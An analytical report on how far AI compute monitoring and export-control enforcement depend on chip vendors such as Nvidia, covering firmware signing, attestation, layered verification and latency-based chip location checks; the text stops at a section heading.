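# Independence of AI Compute Monitoring and Enforcement from Chip Vendors

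## How AI chips are monitored and where the vendor comes in

AI compute monitoring means checking what people do with accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI models and to run finished models to answer requests (inference). Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and they can't be copied over a network as data and algorithms can, so they are a natural target for government monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. It traces their supply chain to a few firms, chiefly Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication.

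That concentration makes oversight easier, but it also leaves much of the monitoring equipment in the hands of a company that has products to sell and answers to one government. The company that designs and sells an accelerator (the vendor) usually writes the low-level code that runs on it, and often sells the networking and management software around it. Most of the instruments already in place that could show a regulator what a cluster did last month are therefore the vendor's own.

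### What is in the rack

Accelerators are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators. Its servers are flat trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs, two host CPUs and four network interface controllers (NICs).

The accelerator does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package hold the model's weights (its learned numbers) and intermediate results. An Nvidia GPU also reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for housekeeping and security. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Whoever writes its code can therefore see, and in principle alter, whatever the accelerator is doing.

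Fast links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, join all 72 accelerators through switches in separate trays, so the rack can work on one model as a single machine. Traffic to other racks leaves through the NICs and crosses a backend network of Ethernet or InfiniBand switches. A separate frontend network leads to storage and the internet. The host CPU runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators. There is also a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor with its own management network. Cloudflare, which runs a large fleet of servers, says the BMC can monitor the hardware, update the host's start-up code and switch the host off and on.

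| Part | Usual designer | Who writes its firmware | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia; also AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei | The designer | Only a buyer who changes to another make |
| HBM | Memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix | Little or nothing to program at present | Nobody, once the accelerator has left the factory |
| Links and switches between accelerators | Nvidia, in an Nvidia rack | Nvidia | Nobody but Nvidia |
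| NIC | Nvidia, in its standard racks | Nvidia | A large operator with its own design |
| Backend network switch | Nvidia or another network equipment maker | The switch maker | The operator |
| Host CPU | Nvidia in its newest racks; Intel or AMD in many others | The CPU designer and the server maker | The server maker, at the design stage |
| BMC | A specialist chip firm such as ASPEED | The server maker, a firmware company or an open-source project | The operator, where the BMC sits on a plug-in module |

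A complete rack offers less variety of vendors. For its current Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia lists 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, network interface cards, data processing units (programmable network processors) and NVLink switches, all its own. In March 2026 Nvidia added a seventh chip to the platform.

The NIC and the BMC are the components that parties other than the chip vendor can most easily supply or replace. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon fits its own NICs in its NVL72 systems, and that the NVL72 mostly follows an open standard for a plug-in management module, which an operator can swap without replacing the motherboard. BMC firmware also comes from several suppliers. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* calls OpenBMC the most widely adopted open-source BMC firmware and examines separate versions from IBM, Intel and Supermicro. But having more suppliers does not always make the firmware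 more open. Eclypsium's *Vulnerable Firmware in the Supply Chain of Enterprise Servers* recounts that researchers traced two serious flaws in an older Lenovo server to a third-party firmware product running on an ASPEED chip, and that weaknesses in the same supplier's firmware put servers from seven other manufacturers at risk.

Even with an independent BMC, the vendor still has a role in managing its own chips. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes a management controller on the GPU tray, the HMC, that is separate from the BMC on the motherboard. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* instructions for a newer Nvidia-based server likewise have the administrator check both the HMC and the BMC.

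### Firmware, keys and signed statements

Firmware is low-level code that runs on a device's own processors and governs its basic behaviour. A server has separate firmware for its GPUs, switches, CPUs and controllers. A firmware update can change what a device does or reports without anyone touching the hardware.

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed with an approved key. Many devices add rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version with known flaws. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the hardware vendor typically has the authority to approve firmware, but they think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier by revoking the vendor's key.

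A root of trust is the small piece of hardware that holds the keys that all later security checks depend on. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares three: the one in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs; Google's Titan, which backs its TPUs; and Microsoft's Cerberus. Each comes from a company that also sells the accelerators or the cloud service that relies on it.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. The device signs with a private key that the device's owner should be unable to read, and a remote party checks the signature against a certificate, which normally comes from the vendor.

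Confidential computing combines these pieces, using hardware features to shield a computation from the machine's owner and attest to what ran. Baker and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other could use it. Both would inspect a program in advance and supply encrypted data that only that program can open. The hardware would then run the program without leaks, and a signature would confirm that the result came from the agreed program. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, running confidential safety evaluations.

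The technology has spread quickly. Nvidia's early version covered a single server when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025; for Vera Rubin, Nvidia advertises coverage of the whole rack. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, found that none of four large AI providers offered it through the interfaces customers use to reach their models, and attributed this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Even with wider use, the vendor would still have a role. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes such protected environments as fast but dependent on trust in the hardware vendor. It favours cryptographic proofs, which need no trust in the hardware, and treats the computation they require as the main obstacle.

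### Who checks whom, and why

Writers on verification usually describe two parties. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calls them the Prover, who runs a cluster and makes claims about it, and the Verifier, who audits those claims. The Prover is the operator, whether an AI developer or a cloud company, and has physical access to the accelerators. The Verifier may be a regulator, a foreign state or an international body. The vendor is a third party whose equipment both of the others use, though it neither makes nor audits the claims.

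Monitoring reports how chips are used, while enforcement limits or stops their use. One form of enforcement is offline licensing, in which a chip keeps working only while it receives fresh signed licences. Enforcement needs stronger protection against tampering. Petrie and Aarne argue that a casing that reveals tampering is enough for monitoring, since an inspector can find the damage later, but that a promise about future use needs a casing that disables the accelerator before an attacker gets past the controls. Enforcement also gives someone the power to restrict chips. Baker and colleagues warn that this power could be used adversarially, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, or a licensing scheme in which the verifier sees every licence but cannot refuse one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes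 a design in which the power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

People propose such controls for three purposes, and the vendor's position differs in each.

The most immediate reason to monitor chips is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China and other countries, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion. Proposals for enforcing these controls therefore centre on a chip's location. The verifier is the vendor's own government, which can give the vendor orders, but the vendor earns money from sales that a stricter check might stop. The vendor may also have its own reasons to want monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that it could help a chip company keep third-country markets open, or catch customers who train AI on cheaper gaming GPUs in breach of its terms.

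Domestic regulators check companies in their own jurisdiction. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to let only a few trusted employees know, for fear of whistleblowers, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which involved dozens of people. A trusted cloud provider might do the checking, and moderately secure hardware could be enough.

Agreements between rival states are much harder because the cheat may be a government with hundreds of specialists, and the vendor is likely to be a company from one side. A Chinese inspector who accepts an Nvidia attestation relies on an American company to vouch for an American cluster. An American inspector at a cluster of Huawei chips has the same problem.

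### One claim on its way to the verifier

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster ran only inference last month. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to establish that the declared jobs ran as declared, that they have the properties the rule requires, and that nothing undeclared ran on the cluster. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the third. Whether the operator has a second, hidden cluster is a separate question.

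The evidence starts on the accelerator, where hardware counters tally operations and memory accesses, and firmware reads them out. The verifier cannot see into the chip, so it relies on the vendor for counters that miss nothing and firmware that reports the counts unaltered. Secure boot gives some assurance that the operator has not replaced the firmware, because it checks that the vendor approved the code. However, it does not show what the code does, and it does not prevent the vendor from signing a second version for a particular customer or at a government's request.

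The chip then signs its log. The verifier relies on the vendor to certify that the signing key is inside a genuine chip, and to have kept no copy of the key. Anyone with a copy could sign a log showing a month of inference for accelerators that were actually training. Petrie and Aarne also list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their own system, and if the vendor's firmware controls the clock, the verifier has to trust the vendor for the log's dates as well.

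A genuine log may still be incomplete. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme by the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a session key signs the code and data that arrive later. This record is hard to forge, but the operator can run other software that keeps no record. As a remedy, Baker and colleagues outline a permanent form of secure boot that makes the chip always run the logging code. The verifier would then depend on the vendor's secure boot to ensure that the log is complete as well as authentic.

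Network traffic offers a possible cross-check, because large training runs move a great deal of data between accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on the links between machines, and Cankaya and colleagues cite it for the idea that bandwidth limits could separate one kind of workload from another. But if the traffic figures come from the vendor's NICs and switches, the verifier is relying on the vendor for both sets of data.

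Re-running a sample of the declared work depends on the vendor much less. If the operator has falsified a fraction *p* of its records, a verifier who checks *k* of them at random will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks expose misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however many records there are. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software to the last bit if it knows the hardware setup, software versions, model weights, division of work among chips and changing batch size (the number of requests processed together). An exact match matters because an operator could use unexplained rounding differences as cover for modified software that hides extra computation. The verifier will probably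 need the vendor's chips to reproduce the result, but it can run them on its own premises. Sampling cannot find a job that the operator left out of the records.

Finally, someone must decide whether the recorded work counts as inference. This can be hard to tell, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) also has a model generate large amounts of text. Petrie and Aarne list the detection of reinforcement learning among the checks that researchers have yet to develop. The vendor need not be involved in that judgement, but it is involved in the counters, the firmware, the signing keys, the clock, the completeness of the log and the traffic figures. Some proposals would instead gather the same information from small auditable processors beside the accelerator, taps on the network cables or meters on the power supply. Which parts of the monitoring can a verifier remove from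 the vendor's control?

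## What independence from a vendor means

A monitoring tool can be independent of the vendor in one respect and dependent on it in another. Suppose a company builds a power meter for server racks without Nvidia's help, but the meter's software uses Nvidia's published performance figures to estimate computation from power use. Nvidia still has some influence over the estimate, and calling the meter "independent" hides that influence. It is more useful to look separately at each job needed to keep a control working and ask what the vendor could do if it held that job.

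Writers on auditing have drawn part of this distinction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats independence as a property of the auditor, who should be a genuine third party with carefully managed conflicts of interest. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), on audits of AI agents, also grades the independence of the substrate, meaning whatever the audit runs on. For example, an inspector who has no financial ties to Nvidia but works entirely from Nvidia's logs is independent, though the substrate is not.

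### Six functions and four questions

The test used here, which comes from neither work, divides a control into six functions: designing it, manufacturing it, signing and updating its firmware, producing the measurements, analysing and reporting them, and supplying and repairing the equipment. For each function, the test is whether the vendor could produce a false "compliant" or "violation" result, switch the control off or read the operator's data without help from the operator or the verifier.

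| Function in the vendor's hands | False "compliant" | False "violation" | Switch the control off | Read the operator's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes, through a hidden weakness | Yes, the same way | Yes, through a hidden command | Only if the device can send data out |
| Manufacture | Yes, by altering the circuit or keeping copies of the keys | Yes, the same way | Yes, by altering the circuit | Only if the device can send data out |
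| Signing and updating | Yes, with altered firmware | Yes, with altered firmware | Yes, with altered firmware or by refusing to sign updates | Only if the device can send data out |
| Source of the measurements | Yes, by leaving work out | Yes, by adding work that never ran | Yes, by cutting the feed | Not through this function alone |
| Analysis and reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withholding reports | Yes, whatever data the analysis uses |
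| Supply and repair | Only by substituting a doctored device | Only by substituting a doctored device | Yes, by withholding spares | Only if returned devices still hold logs |

A verifier can take over five of these functions and still depend on the vendor for a true result. Some abuses by the vendor would be much harder than others. One person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because software enforces approvals and engineers test for anomalies. Signing an altered firmware file may take far fewer people, and the vendor can do it years after selling the chip.

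Some abuses are also easier to notice than others. The verifier can see when a control stops reporting, and an agreement can treat missing reports as grounds for an inspection, while a false report of compliance gives no warning. But a company can also keep a control switched off by never offering it. *Beyond Training* found this problem with attested inference.

The last column has the simplest remedy. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators physically limit what a monitoring device can send, often by keeping it off the internet. If the device has no channel out of the data centre, a hidden function in it cannot send out the operator's data. The same measure makes it harder to sabotage many devices at once by sending them a command.

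A control can therefore pass some parts of the test and fail others. For instance, it might protect against false verdicts but still let the vendor shut it down.

### What independence does not guarantee

An independent device may still be insecure. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a dedicated security module from Intel in 2020, despite its high security certification. A specialist firm's monitoring device could have similar flaws. A vendor's security features may work well against a dishonest operator, and a verifier may have good reasons to trust them, but it still has to trust them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

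Open-source design helps outsiders find flaws. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues that a hardware security laboratory does 90% of its test attacks on open-source systems because they are much easier to study. But a published design does not prove that the installed chip matches it or reveal who can sign the chip's firmware. Baker and colleagues also warn that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip. Even if a chip matches its public design, the design itself may contain a planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that parties who distrust each other should design such devices together and justify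 every choice, so that a choice with a hidden motive stands out.

Two devices from the same vendor can protect against breakdowns, but not against the vendor itself. Redundancy across separate parties protects against more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes schemes in which several providers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. These schemes need only one honest provider, even if the user does not know which one.

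Independence from the vendor is different from independence from the operator, which vendors' tools often have. Confidential computing, for example, protects against the machine's owner but not against the chip's maker. A tool that is independent of the vendor may also still be subject to the vendor's government. The US government can give orders to an American sensor company as well as to Nvidia, even if the two companies have no connection.

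### Four hard cases

A monitoring device from another company still depends on the chip vendor if it reads the vendor's telemetry, the readings that chips report about themselves. If the vendor's firmware leaves a training job out of those readings, the device will report that no training took place, even if the other company built it well and analyses the data honestly. An outside dashboard that drew on the same readings as Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own tracking service, would have this weakness. More analysts would not help, because they would all be working from the same readings. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents that jointly approve decisions fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence, even when they use different models. The outside device does at least keep its own copy of the data, so the vendor cannot rewrite the record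 later.

A device that Nvidia itself makes to a published design could be more independent than the outside company's telemetry reader, if Nvidia also gives up sole control of the signing keys and the device takes its own measurements. Outsiders can examine the published design for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe how outsiders can also check the manufacturing, by stripping sample chips layer by layer, photographing each layer under an electron microscope, and confirming that the circuit matches the published one with nothing added. Together, these measures would leave Nvidia few ways to falsify a result.

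Google both designs and operates its TPUs. When the vendor is also the operator, two of the four questions matter much less, because a company has little reason to spy on itself or accuse itself of a violation. But the danger of a false "compliant" is much greater. Forging a log in another company's Nvidia cluster requires Nvidia to lie for its customer or the customer to defeat Nvidia's security. In a cluster of in-house chips, the party with a reason to cheat already holds the keys, so the chips' attestation adds little to the company's word. The question about reading data matters again if the company rents the chips to others.

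Finally, a device may be independent of the vendor and still leave one party in complete control. If a US government laboratory designed, built and ran a monitoring device without Nvidia, the device would pass every part of the test. But a Chinese operator would object that the US government could now do everything the test was meant to prevent Nvidia from doing. The same questions therefore apply to each state that handles the device.

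Aarne and Petrie propose one solution for two blocs that distrust each other. Each bloc designs and makes its own security processor to the same specification, all data passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can then forge a result alone, and other countries can rely on the device if they believe the two will not collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Either bloc alone could also lock the device by deliberately causing a mismatch.

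### What a shared flaw costs

Dependence on one vendor matters most when a verifier expects several checks to back each other up. Suppose two checks miss a violation with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and a flaw that they share defeats both with probability *c*. If the shared flaw is present, both checks miss. If it is absent, which has probability 1 − *c*, the violation escapes only if each check happens to miss it separately. The total chance of a miss is:

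*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>

If each check misses 10% of violations and they share no flaw, the chance that both miss a violation is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. With *c* = 0.05, it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. The next table compares this with two ways of improving the checks.

| Chance of a shared flaw (*c*) | Two checks, each missing 10% | Two better checks, each missing 5% | Three checks, each missing 10% |
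|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

Better or additional checks help a great deal when the checks share no flaw, but very little when they do, because the chance of a miss cannot fall below *c*. In the 5% row, a verifier would gain more by reducing the chance of a shared flaw to 1% than by adding a third check with the same flaw.

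Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes their "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a cause in common with other components. In the example with *c* = 0.05, each check on its own misses 14.5% of violations, and the shared flaw accounts for about a third of those misses. The paper also cites research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope of making different mistakes. The researchers concluded that the mistakes were not independent.

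Changing suppliers can reduce shared dependence without removing it, as an experiment with AI agents shows. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents that used the same model. One agent failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. If those failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Pairs with models from different vendors also failed together more often than chance would predict, though the link was weaker. These are software agents, and some missions may have been hard for any model, so the figures are not direct evidence about chips.

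The formula also treats the shared flaw as an accident. But a vendor that chooses to help a customer, or has to obey its government, can deliberately exploit the flaw during a particular violation. For that violation, *c* is close to 1, even if its average is small.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues claim that states could build six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers everything the verifier has to establish, including that the operator has no hidden cluster. A complete layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. The vendor's role differs greatly from layer to layer.

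| Layer | What it does | Where it may still rely on the chip vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records and signs what it runs | Design, firmware, keys and measurements |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Access to proprietary links; how the chip interprets its instructions |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power and other physical signals, while trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Performance specifications; chips for the re-runs |
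| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | No direct reliance |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No direct reliance |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence by their own means | No direct reliance |

Baker and colleagues designed the taps and sensors to avoid trusting the accelerator, but they acknowledge that some trust is still needed in places. For example, a vendor could understate a chip's performance, in which case power readings that seem to match the declared jobs may leave room for undeclared ones. A verifier would need to do extra work to check for this, such as comparing new chips with known ones or examining the circuits directly.

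Re-running the operator's work on the vendor's chips raises a similar problem. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor in those chips could compromise the test and defeat the purpose of using separate devices. They suggest converting the code to run on hardware the verifier trusts, or modelling the chip's expected behaviour. Software could also imitate the chip, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which rules out all but very small tests. The strongest kind of network tap would require changes to the vendor's proprietary hardware. Baker and colleagues say that taps placed further from the chip might serve more as a supplement to re-running work than as "an independent guarantee".

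The three technical layers all depend partly on the vendor. A government can weaken the three personnel layers in a different way, by confining a violation to a few loyal, closely watched specialists. Whistleblowing is then less likely, interviewers have fewer people to catch out, and foreign intelligence services have fewer sources. Keeping the group small may become easier. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people such projects need.

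Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose each of three technical layers misses 10% of violations and each of three personnel layers misses 50%. If all six failed independently, one violation in 8,000 would escape. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all the technical layers and a 20% chance of a weakness that defeats all the personnel layers. The technical group then misses about 5% of violations and the personnel group 30%, so about one violation in 65 escapes both.

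The case for independence is much stronger between the technical and personnel layers than within either group. A backdoor in a chip does not stop an engineer from talking, and planting one increases the number of people who might talk. Baker and colleagues also say that personnel layers can expose attempts to defeat the technical ones. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, says the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

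### How much independence each purpose needs

A verifier does not always need six layers, or complete freedom from the vendor. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates their readiness on a four-point scale:

- currently deployable: a working prototype or product exists;
- near-term: the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research;
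- requires R&D: the idea is plausible but has no working prototype;
- speculative: there is only a concept, with no clear way to build it.

Ansari then judges how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and voluntary self-regulation by industry. The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. These include counters in the chip that measure computation, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and off-switches in the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

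Exceptions include physical inspection, coarse power monitoring and some controls on the chip supply chain, which Ansari rates as deployable now. All of them would be useful for a treaty. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, not a formal survey of experts. A mechanism's readiness is also a poor guide to its independence from vendors. Counting chips in person or metering a building's power supply requires little from the vendor but gives only a rough picture. Commercial attestation gives more detail and is fairly close to use because vendors have already built much of it, so a regulator who adopts it also accepts the vendors' role in it.

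For domestic regulation, that may be acceptable. Ansari argues that existing regimes can work with cloud companies' records, checks on customers' identities, software that recognises training jobs, and the power to refuse service, though the identity checks count only as near-term on Ansari's scale. Most of this evidence comes from cloud companies rather than the chip's maker. Where cloud companies cooperate, Ansari would also reuse the performance counters in existing chips, but concedes that these are the weakest option against a determined cheat because software can reach them through the firmware.

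*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential AI safety audits, defends vendor trust more directly. It accepts that an auditor has to trust AMD or Intel for the lowest layers of a processor's firmware, which the auditor cannot inspect. The auditor already depends on the same company to sign the attestation. The attestation also identifies the firmware's security version, so the auditor can reject an old one. Most importantly, every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to target a particular victim. Trusting the vendor is reasonable for an ordinary audit, because the auditor is worried about cheating by the operator, and a chip company that protected one customer would be risking its whole business.

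This argument is stronger against the operator than against the vendor, because the vendor writes the firmware and is also the source of the assurance that everyone gets the same version. It is weak when the operator designed the chip. It is strongest when the regulator has legal power over the vendor, which is not always the case. A European regulator checking a European company's Nvidia cluster is enforcing domestic law, but Nvidia and its home government are outside Europe. In these cases the regulator needs at least one source of measurements that the vendor does not control.

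For export control, the US government may be content to let an American vendor design and manufacture a location check. But because the vendor has an interest in sales, the government needs a way to test a "compliant" result independently, such as by inspecting a sample of sites. Foreign buyers will care more about whether a device could read their data or falsely accuse them, since either risk gives them a reason to choose another supplier.

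An agreement between rival governments needs the most independence from the vendor. Each side must be confident that neither the vendor nor the other government can forge a result, and each will want assurance that the other cannot shut down its clusters or read its data. Ansari considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it could affect an entire production run. In the formula, such a backdoor is a flaw shared by every check that relies on those chips.

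Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Until such equipment exists, physical access to data centres can partly substitute for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. That would establish where the declared chips are without relying on the vendor, but it would not reveal what they are computing.

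## Tracking tools run by the chip vendor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, has few inspectors to visit data centres and count chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has so few resources that cracking down on chip smuggling has proved almost impossible. Nvidia now offers to do part of the work. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence. The service lets them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are.

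This control depends on the vendor about as much as a control can. Nvidia designs the chip, certifies its keys, and decides whether the evidence from the chip is valid.

### How Fleet Intelligence identifies a chip

Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance product. Nvidia's description of the service mostly covers overheating, faulty memory, slow links and idle chips. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the host, the GPUs and the network and streams it to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see the whole fleet on a dashboard. The agent cannot change any settings on the server. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and a customer can write a sample of the output to a local file to see what data the agent sends.

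The identity check is a separate process, which runs daily or on demand:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware.
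5. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the customer can download a report.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia recognises, but not where the GPU is. A smuggler in Shanghai could run the agent, forward its messages through a server in Malaysia and pass every day.

Nvidia describes signing the identity evidence, but not the readings on power, use and faults. The agent runs on a machine that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator might be able to alter those readings before they leave the machine. Publishing the code lets customers check what Nvidia collects, but it also shows dishonest operators which readings to fake.

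Another gap is that the identity check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. The hardware does not seem to be the obstacle, because Hopper GPUs have a root of trust, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a chip-tracking law, says that working prototypes of location checks already exist on the H100. A neocloud could currently install Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia requires, and still have no signed proof from the service of which Hopper chips it holds.

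### What message delay can show

Before Nvidia released the software, an Nvidia official said that it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, TRT World reported.

The principle is simple. A server sends a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the time between the two. If the round trip takes a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than:

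*d* = *vt* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. A round trip of 10 ms leaves 5 ms for each direction, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre (200,000 km/s) | Greatest distance by radio (300,000 km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
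| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

A cautious verifier would use the last column, because an operator could send part of the traffic over a radio link, where signals travel faster than in ordinary fibre. Only the server needs an accurate clock, so the operator gains nothing by tampering with the clock on the chip.

A recent case shows how timing a chip's replies to a server could help detect smuggling. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai are about 3,800 km apart, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 ms to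 answer a server in Kuala Lumpur by fibre, or 25 ms by radio. If chips in Malaysia had to answer a server there within 20 ms, the smuggled chips would fail the test however their new owner routed the traffic.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal travels faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little. The operator may have delayed it, cables rarely run straight, and every router on the way adds time. An honest data centre with a poor connection may appear to be in another country, so a verifier would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling. The method is also weak near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, a round trip of under 2 ms, and ordinary network delays could easily hide such a small difference. Using more servers helps, because each reply time defines a circle around the server, and the chip has to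 be inside all of the circles.

The chip also takes time to compute its reply. If the signal's round trip takes 10 ms and the chip needs 30 ms to sign its answer, the server measures 40 ms. A signal could travel 4,000 km through fibre and back in that time, so a measurement from Kuala Lumpur can no longer rule out Shanghai. A designer can avoid this by having the chip prepare a secret answer before the timed exchange and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, so that the timed reply takes almost no computation.

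The location check also depends on what answers the message. If the agent on the host answers, a smuggler could leave an ordinary server in Malaysia to reply quickly while the GPUs in Shanghai supply the signed evidence of identity. To link the two checks, the chip's own key has to prove that this particular chip gave the timed reply. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) points out that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location in an audit.

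### What someone else could run

Much of this work does not have to be Nvidia's. A regulator could take over several steps without any change to the chip.

| Step | Could a third party do it? | What it would still need from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and install the agent | Yes, because the code is public | The GPU's driver and firmware underneath |
| Produce the signed evidence | No, it happens inside the chip | The chip's key and the firmware that takes the measurements |
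| Check the signature | Yes | Nvidia's certificates, and word of any it has cancelled |
| Compare the firmware with the expected version | Yes | The reference values |
| Time the replies | Yes, with its own servers | The chip's key, to show which chip replied |
| Keep the records and report on them | Yes | Nothing |
| Match each chip to its buyer | Yes | Sales records |

Leaving Nvidia out of attestation is hard, even for a competitor. Intel runs an attestation service for systems that combine a protected CPU with a protected GPU. The service verifies the CPU's evidence itself but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, NRAS. Intel could perhaps check the GPU's evidence itself, but it would still need certificates and reference values from Nvidia.

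Timing the chips' responses is probably the most valuable step for a regulator to take over. If BIS or a foreign government ran the servers and kept the results, Nvidia could not alter or omit a location record. If Nvidia had kept a copy of a chip's key, it could still cheat by having a machine in the right country answer in the chip's name. But that would be deliberate forgery, a much more serious step than failing to follow up a suspicious reading.

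Sales records are easier to overlook. Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. Without that information, his government would not know which chips should respond to its timing servers, even if it put them in every Malaysian city.

### How an optional tool became a requirement

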